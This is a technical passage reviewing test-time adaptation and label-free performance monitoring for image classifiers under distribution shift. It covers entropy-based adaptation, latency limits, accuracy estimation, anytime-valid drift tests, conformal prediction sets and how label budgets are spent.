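Entropy can fail to distinguish good runs from bad ones even when their settings are identical. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of only 34.6%.

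Shamsi and colleagues respond by keeping several copies of the normalisation parameters. Each copy adapts with different optimiser settings, a penalty pushes the copies apart, and the method averages their predictions. On a vision transformer adapting to one image at a time, DeYO's accuracy over all corruptions was 60.6%. Averaging several copies without a penalty raised it to 62.2%, and adding the best penalty raised it to 63.4%. More than half of the gain therefore came from averaging alone.

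Averaging several copies of the model makes the result depend less on chance in any single run, but all the copies can still fail at the same time. In a test of a ResNet-50 on foggy images with shifting class frequencies, DeYO's accuracy was 1.0%. The best version with several copies reached 15.8%, less than half the frozen model's 33.6%.

### When predictions have a deadline

An update also takes time, and a late prediction may be useless. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) compared nine adaptation methods with a frozen ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C under 16 time constraints. On their graphics card, the frozen network took 38.7 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images. Tent took 97.1 milliseconds and SAR took 195.2, mainly because they compute gradients after each prediction, which delays the next batch.

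In the strictest test with fixed deadlines, a batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, and a model that was still busy could miss it. Missed batches counted as wrong. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on these batches | Accuracy on the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 100.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| New statistics only | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 |
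| ETA | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

A method that processes a share α of the batches beats the frozen model only if its accuracy on those batches exceeds the frozen model's accuracy divided by α. CMF would need an accuracy above about 73%. Without time limits, CMF was the best method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. Across all 240 combinations of corruption and time constraint, it lost to another method in 211 and to the frozen model in 79. When the time between batches was four times as long, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without a time limit.

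The comparison depends heavily on the penalty for missed batches. If a frozen copy of the network handled the batches that Tent missed, accuracy on the whole stream would be about 27%, compared with 18.2% for the frozen model alone. Sreeram and colleagues exclude this option because small devices often cannot run two models at once. They also warn against applying their rankings to other hardware.

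In another test, the limit applied to the total extra computation. With one second per corruption, Tent could adapt on only 2.3% of the batches before it had to stop. Its accuracy on the remaining batches was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because it had processed too few batches for reliable normalisation statistics. SHOT-IM, another gradient-based method, kept the source statistics and was 32.2% accurate after it stopped.

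## Monitoring without labels, and what a few labels add

The operator of a deployed model may want to know whether the inputs have changed, whether the error has risen, and whether the latest update helped. The operator can detect a change in the inputs from unlabelled data, without any assumption about the labels, by testing whether recent inputs differ from the source inputs by more than sampling noise. The test has to allow for temporal correlation.

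Whether the error has risen also depends on labels. Under covariate shift with overlap, the source labels and the density ratio determine the current error, as in the snow example. Without that assumption, the inputs provide little information about the error, as the comparison of Worlds A and C showed.

Unlabelled data can put an upper limit on how much an update changes a model's error rate, because the rate can change only through inputs on which the old and new versions make different predictions. If an update changes 2% of the predictions, the error rate can rise or fall by at most two percentage points. Finding out whether it rose or fell requires labels.

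### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the source distribution, the current inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p(y | x) on the stream. Particular classifiers can be exceptions. For example, a model that classifies 3 and 4 correctly and labels 5 as 1 and 6 as 0 has a 25% error rate in both World A and World B.

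No single estimator can therefore be right under both covariate shift and label shift. Take the wildlife model that recognises 90% of foxes and labels 20% of badgers as foxes. Suppose images come in only two kinds, fox-like and badger-like, and foxes and badgers are equally common in the source data. The model's error is then 15%, and it labels 55% of the animals as foxes. Suppose this share rises to 76% on the stream. Under label shift, 80% of the animals are now foxes and the error has fallen to 12%. Under covariate shift, 18.2% of fox-like images still show badgers and 11.1% of badger-like ones still show foxes, so the error has risen to 16.5%.

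Garg and colleagues make the same point with two normal distributions. They state that the two error estimates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because the estimates are equal if the classes are equally common in the source data and the decision threshold lies midway between the two means.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) uses labelled source examples to set a threshold on the model's confidence. If the model misclassifies 10% of held-out source examples, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of the held-out examples fall below it. It then estimates the error on the stream as the share of inputs that fall below this threshold. The estimate is exact when the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of wrong predictions above it. Setting the threshold this way makes the two numbers equal on the held-out source data, but they can differ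 on the stream.

The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The disagreement column uses two networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet classes into broader categories. A "new subgroups" test contains kinds of animal or object that did not appear in training.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
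|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, new data collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

All these figures use confidences recalibrated on source data. Recalibration usually helped, but on the ImageNet corruptions it raised ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

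ATC has the lowest error in every row, but its error on new subgroups is large. An operator without labels cannot tell which row of the table applies. Garg and colleagues also examine a simple model with one reliable and one unreliable feature. ATC stays accurate when the unreliable feature's link to the label strengthens or weakens. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

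### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The rate at which models disagree can equal their error rate. Suppose that 80% of the networks produced by a training procedure label an image "fox" and 20% label it "badger". Two random networks disagree about the image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If images with this split show foxes 80% of the time and badgers 20% of the time, a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The argument requires the vote shares to match the label frequencies on the stream. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement understates their error rate.

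During adaptation, the operator usually has only one network, and its confidence may be a product of the updates. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, create the extra predictions by randomly switching off parts of the adapted network, as in dropout. They run ten such versions on each batch and measure how often these disagree with the full network. A collapsed network would agree with itself and appear accurate, so they multiply the disagreement by

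(H / H_max)⁻³,

where H is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and H_max is its highest possible value. If H is half of H_max, the factor is 8, and a disagreement of 8% becomes an estimated error of 64%.

The next table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimates on a stream that passes through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. Tent and EATA lost accuracy on this stream, while SAR and CoTTA gained accuracy.

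| Adaptation method | Average confidence | Accuracy on held-out source data | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 58.3 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| EATA | 76.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| SAR | 24.1 | 38.2 | 6.7 |
| CoTTA | 36.3 | 46.1 | 6.6 |

Average confidence is the least reliable estimate of accuracy for the collapsed models, which are confident and wrong. Accuracy on source data is a good estimate for those models because they have become inaccurate on everything, but it greatly overestimates the accuracy of the others.

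AETTA is less reliable elsewhere. Its estimates were off by 20.2 points for EATA when the network adapted to each CIFAR-100-C corruption separately, and by 19.2 points for SoTTA, another adaptation method, on a stream of ImageNet-C images. The entropy factor also rises both when the model has collapsed and when a batch really contains few classes. If every image in a batch shows foxes and the model labels them all correctly, H is close to zero and the factor is very large, so even slight disagreement produces a high estimated error.

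An estimate that is typically off by about six points can detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a one-point improvement from an update. Lee and colleagues used their accuracy estimates to decide when to reset a model. They restored the source parameters if the last five estimates were lower than the five before them, or if estimated accuracy fell below 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 points for resetting exactly when the corruption changed. Nearly all of the gain came from Tent (36.8 points) and EATA (48.6 points). The resets lowered the accuracy of SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA by five to six points each.

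### Tests that allow constant checking

A monitor checks a stream repeatedly, which ordinary statistical tests do not allow for. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent batches, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the stream.

Such a test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose that under the null hypothesis a number u, observed in each round, is independent of the past and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it in each round by

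1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε lies between −2 and 2 and may depend only on earlier rounds. If the null hypothesis is true, the average factor is 1 whatever the betting strategy, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole stream.

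With ε = 1, the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.95 give the factors 1.4, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.45. The wealth rises to 1.4 and then 1.82, falls to 1.46, and rises to 2.11, which is weak evidence of a change. If u were 0.8 in every round, the wealth would pass 20 in round 12. Detection takes much longer when the change is small. If the average of u rises only to 0.55, it takes about 200 rounds even with a well-chosen ε.

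The guarantee fails if the rounds are dependent. Consecutive frames from a car at a red light might all have a u of about 0.9, and the wealth would then pass 20 after nine frames without any drift.

### What an alarm certifies

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) applies this kind of bet to the entropy of a classifier's predictions. Its method, POEM, first estimates the distribution of entropies on unlabelled source inputs. For each prediction on the stream, u is the share of source entropies below that prediction's entropy. An alarm is evidence that the entropies no longer follow their source distribution, but neither an alarm nor the lack of one establishes whether the error has risen. With this betting rule, the test also misses changes that leave the average of u at 0.5.

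POEM uses the same bets to adapt the model. For each prediction, it computes a corrected entropy that would have earned the bettor less, and takes a gradient step that moves the actual entropy towards it. The update is therefore meant to restore the source distribution of entropies, while Tent pushes every entropy towards zero. Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common, normally distributed classes centred on −1 and 1. Without shift, entropy matching leaves the threshold close to 0, whereas entropy minimisation moves it until the classifier always predicts −1. When both classes move by 1, matching effectively restores the original accuracy, while minimisation again leaves the classifier predicting only one class.

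Entropy matching also avoids the error that recentring makes when only the class frequencies change. In this symmetric example, the entropy depends only on an input's distance from the threshold, and these distances have the same distribution in both classes. Making one class more common therefore does not change the distribution of entropies, so the ideal matching update does not move the threshold.

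Bar and colleagues assume that each input in the stream is a distorted version of a source input with the same label. If the labels change as in World C, the entropies stay the same, so POEM neither raises an alarm nor adapts. POEM's updates also push the model's entropies towards those on the source data, which is the match its test checks for. If the monitor raises no alarm after adaptation, this shows that the entropies match, but they can match even when the model predicts the wrong labels.

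A test that uses labels can certify more. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal p-values, which compare the model's error on a new labelled example with its errors on n earlier ones. If only one of 99 earlier errors exceeds the new one, the p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.02. When old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, these p-values are uniform and a bettor can use them as u. An alarm is then evidence that the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a shift towards younger patients whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict.

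To avoid such alarms, Prinster and colleagues weight the earlier examples by the density ratio. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 earlier images are snowy. The latest image is also snowy, and only ten earlier images, all of them snowy, have a larger error. The ordinary p-value is about 1%, so a bettor on small p-values gains. If snow is now 20 times as common, each snowy image has a weight of 20, and the p-value is about 20%, which is unremarkable.

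WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone and starts to adapt the weights if that test detects a shift. If the weighted test raises an alarm when the input test has detected no shift, the alarm points to concept drift. If the inputs have also shifted, the alarm indicates a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting.

An alarm from the weighted test is evidence against its null hypothesis as a whole, which includes the assumption that the estimated ratio is accurate, so a poor ratio estimate can set it off. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of their theory left out a necessary assumption about the weights, which they have since added.

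*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses how to monitor a model's risk during adaptation. Without labels, a monitor has to replace the true loss with a proxy, so it can certify a rise in error only if some assumption links the proxy to the true loss. Without that assumption, it cannot distinguish World A from World C.

### Confirming that a correction is close enough

A test may raise no alarm because it has too little data, even when the reweighted source data do not match the stream. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) describes a procedure that instead requires evidence of a match. The operator fixes the weights in advance and chooses some functions of the input, such as whether an image is snowy, with a tolerance for each. The procedure computes intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, contain the current averages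 of all these functions at every point in time. It confirms the correction once every interval lies within the tolerance of that function's weighted source average. If the true difference exceeds the tolerance for any function, the probability of ever confirming the correction is at most δ.

For m functions with values between 0 and 1, one valid interval extends on each side of the running average by

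√(log(2mπ²n² / (6δ)) / (2n))

after n inputs. With one function, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of five percentage points, confirmation takes at least about 4,200 inputs if the running average equals the weighted source average exactly. At ten inputs per round this is 420 rounds, and the standard version of the procedure assumes that the distribution stays fixed during that time. On a drifting stream, the current average may have moved before the intervals are narrow enough.

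The certificate covers only the chosen functions. Choi simulated a correction that matched the stream on five of 20 features. The procedure confirmed the correction in all 500 runs when it checked only those five features, and in no runs when it checked all 20.

Choi also tests whether the weighted source distribution fits the stream better than the unweighted one. This test needs far less data, but passing it shows only that weighting improves the fit. A correction half as strong as the right one passed in every run, after a median of six inputs, although its remaining error was outside the tolerance and the balance procedure never confirmed the correction.

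If the weighted source averages are estimates, the procedure has to allow for their uncertainty. It cannot confirm a correction if the source interval for any function is wider than twice that function's tolerance, which can easily happen when a few large weights reduce the effective sample size. The procedure checks only the inputs, so the labels may have changed even when it confirms a correction.

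### Prediction sets under shift

A model can output a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, instead of estimating the error. Split conformal prediction does this using labelled calibration examples held out of training. Each example gets a score that is high when its correct label fits the model's prediction badly. For a probability of 90%, the set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so it can fail under covariate shift.

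In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version, which Choi uses for deployment after a correction has passed the balance check. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

r(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ r(xⱼ) + r(x)),

where r is the density ratio. The percentile then uses these weights. The new input keeps the remaining weight, r(x) / (Σⱼ r(xⱼ) + r(x)), which the method assigns to an infinitely high score. Suppose that the calibration weights add up to 100 and the new input has a weight of 20. The remaining weight is 20/120, or 16.7%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the set has to include every label. The method thus gives an uninformative answer where the calibration data are too thin to support a useful one.

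The weighted prediction sets need no labels from the stream. If the shift is exactly covariate shift and the ratio is exact, they have at least the chosen coverage on average over inputs. Choi tested them on a regression problem with a misspecified linear model, where the sets were intervals and the target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 81.4 | 3.66 |
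| Weights for half the shift | 83.8 | 4.06 |
| Exact weights | 90.2 | 5.81 |
| Exact weights, also used to fit the model | 90.3 | 3.77 |

Correcting half of the shift recovered less than a third of the lost coverage. Weighting the calibration data restored the coverage. Weighting the training data as well made the intervals much narrower, because a misspecified model then fits the current inputs better.

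Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs neither covariate shift nor a density ratio, but it does need the correct label after each prediction. Let α be the permitted share of misses and αₜ the level used to construct the set in round t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set did not contain the correct label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and so enlarges later sets. Each success raises the level by 0.001.

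A short calculation gives the guarantee. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up all the updates shows that the total number of misses minus αT equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/η. The average miss rate over T rounds thus differs from α by at most

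(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT).

For a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.91/100, or 0.0091, so the long-run coverage is between about 89.1% and 90.9% on any sequence of data, even one with concept drift.

The table shows how a larger step size makes the level adjust faster but less steadily. The third column assumes that a shift has raised the miss rate to 30% and that the rate stays there while the level falls.

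| Step size | Fall in level after one miss | Average rounds to lower the level by 0.05 | Largest coverage gap over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 250 | 0.0901 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 25 | 0.0091 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 0.0010 |

The largest step gives the tightest bound but the least useful sets. Two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the sets then include every label for at least eight rounds. A method that output every label in nine rounds and no label in the tenth would also have 90% coverage without predicting anything, so the guarantee needs an accompanying check on set size.

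### What random labels buy

A random sample of labels from the stream gives an estimate of the error without any assumption about the type of shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate in n independent labelled examples differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). For t = 0.05 and a probability of 5%, n has to be at least 738. For t = 0.01 and the same probability, it has to be 25 times as large, about 18,400.

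These 738 labels could replace a label-free estimate that might be off by one point or by 18. When the stream is drifting, they measure the average error over the period they come from. At ten labels a day, that period is 74 days, so the operator still has to choose a window, as with unlabelled inputs.

Detecting a large rise in error takes fewer labels than measuring the error precisely. An operator who wants an alarm if the error rate exceeds 10% can track the wealth of a hypothetical bettor, which starts at 1, doubles after each wrong prediction and is multiplied by 8/9 after each correct one. The operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by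 about 0.044 per label on average, and an alarm typically comes after about 70 random labels.

Labels are even more informative about an update if the operator collects them for inputs where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2% of inputs. With 738 random labels from that 2%, Hoeffding's inequality gives the difference between the two error rates on these inputs to within ten percentage points. Since the versions make the same predictions on all other inputs, this gives the overall change in error to within 0.2 points. The same number of labels from the whole stream would leave an uncertainty far larger than 2 points, the largest possible change.

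### Choosing which inputs to label

Labels can also be used to train the model. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) obtain labels for selected inputs as they arrive, up to a fixed budget. They choose inputs whose predictions have high entropy. They also keep low-entropy inputs, labeled with the source model's predictions, to stand in for the missing source data and keep the model from forgetting what it learned from that data.

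In one experiment, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 300 inputs from PACS, a collection of images in several visual styles. Training on high-entropy inputs gave a loss of 0.77 on the new style and 0.85 on the source data. Training on low-entropy inputs gave losses of 1.88 on the new style and 0.06 on the source data. Each kind of input gave the lower loss on a different distribution, which supports using both.

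Gui and colleagues also prove that labels lower an upper bound on the error. Let λ₀ be the share of source examples among all the labelled training data. If the source examples have a total weight of λ₀ in training, the excess error on the stream is at most

λ₀A + B.

The quantity A combines the estimated distance between the distributions, its sampling margin and the joint error, while B depends on the complexity of the model and the total number of labelled examples. Without labels from the stream, λ₀ is 1 and the bound is A + B. If 5% of the training data come from the stream, the term with A falls by only 5%. Choosing the best weight can reduce the bound further, but the error may not fall with it.

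Labels chosen for training give a biased estimate of a model's error. If a model is wrong on about 40% of the tenth of inputs with the highest entropy and about 5% of the rest, its overall error is about 8.5%, but labels from that tenth alone would suggest 40%. They would also include none of the model's confident mistakes, even if the model had collapsed. An operator who needs labels for both training and monitoring can reserve part of the labeling budget for a random sample.

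Niu and colleagues distinguish updating a model during deployment from storing feedback for later offline training. A label budget can be used for either, but offline training does not improve predictions until the retrained model is deployed.

### Labels that arrive late

Even when every input eventually gets a label, a delay makes the error estimate out of date. If fraud labels take three months, the latest estimate describes the transactions of three months ago and, if the model adapts, the parameters it had then. The operator can address the second problem by storing the inputs and running the current model on them once the labels arrive, but the estimate still describes old data.

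Importance weighting can then adjust these examples to the current inputs. It requires p(y | x) to have stayed the same for three months, a weaker condition than stability since the original training. It still cannot reveal concept drift within that period, so a new type of fraud may go unnoticed until its first labels arrive. The late labels may also be unrepresentative, because a bank usually learns the outcomes only of transactions it allowed, and changing the model changes which transactions it allows.

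Adaptive conformal inference can handle delayed labels, but its coverage guarantee becomes weaker. If each label arrives D rounds late, misses from up to D earlier rounds can keep lowering the level after it has fallen below 0. The argument for the coverage bound still works for the rounds whose labels have arrived, but the gap between actual and target coverage can grow by about D/T over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a delay of 500 rounds can raise the bound on this gap from 0.9 to as much as about 5.9 percentage points. If labels arrive for only 1,000 rounds, the bound for those rounds is 9.1 points even without delay.
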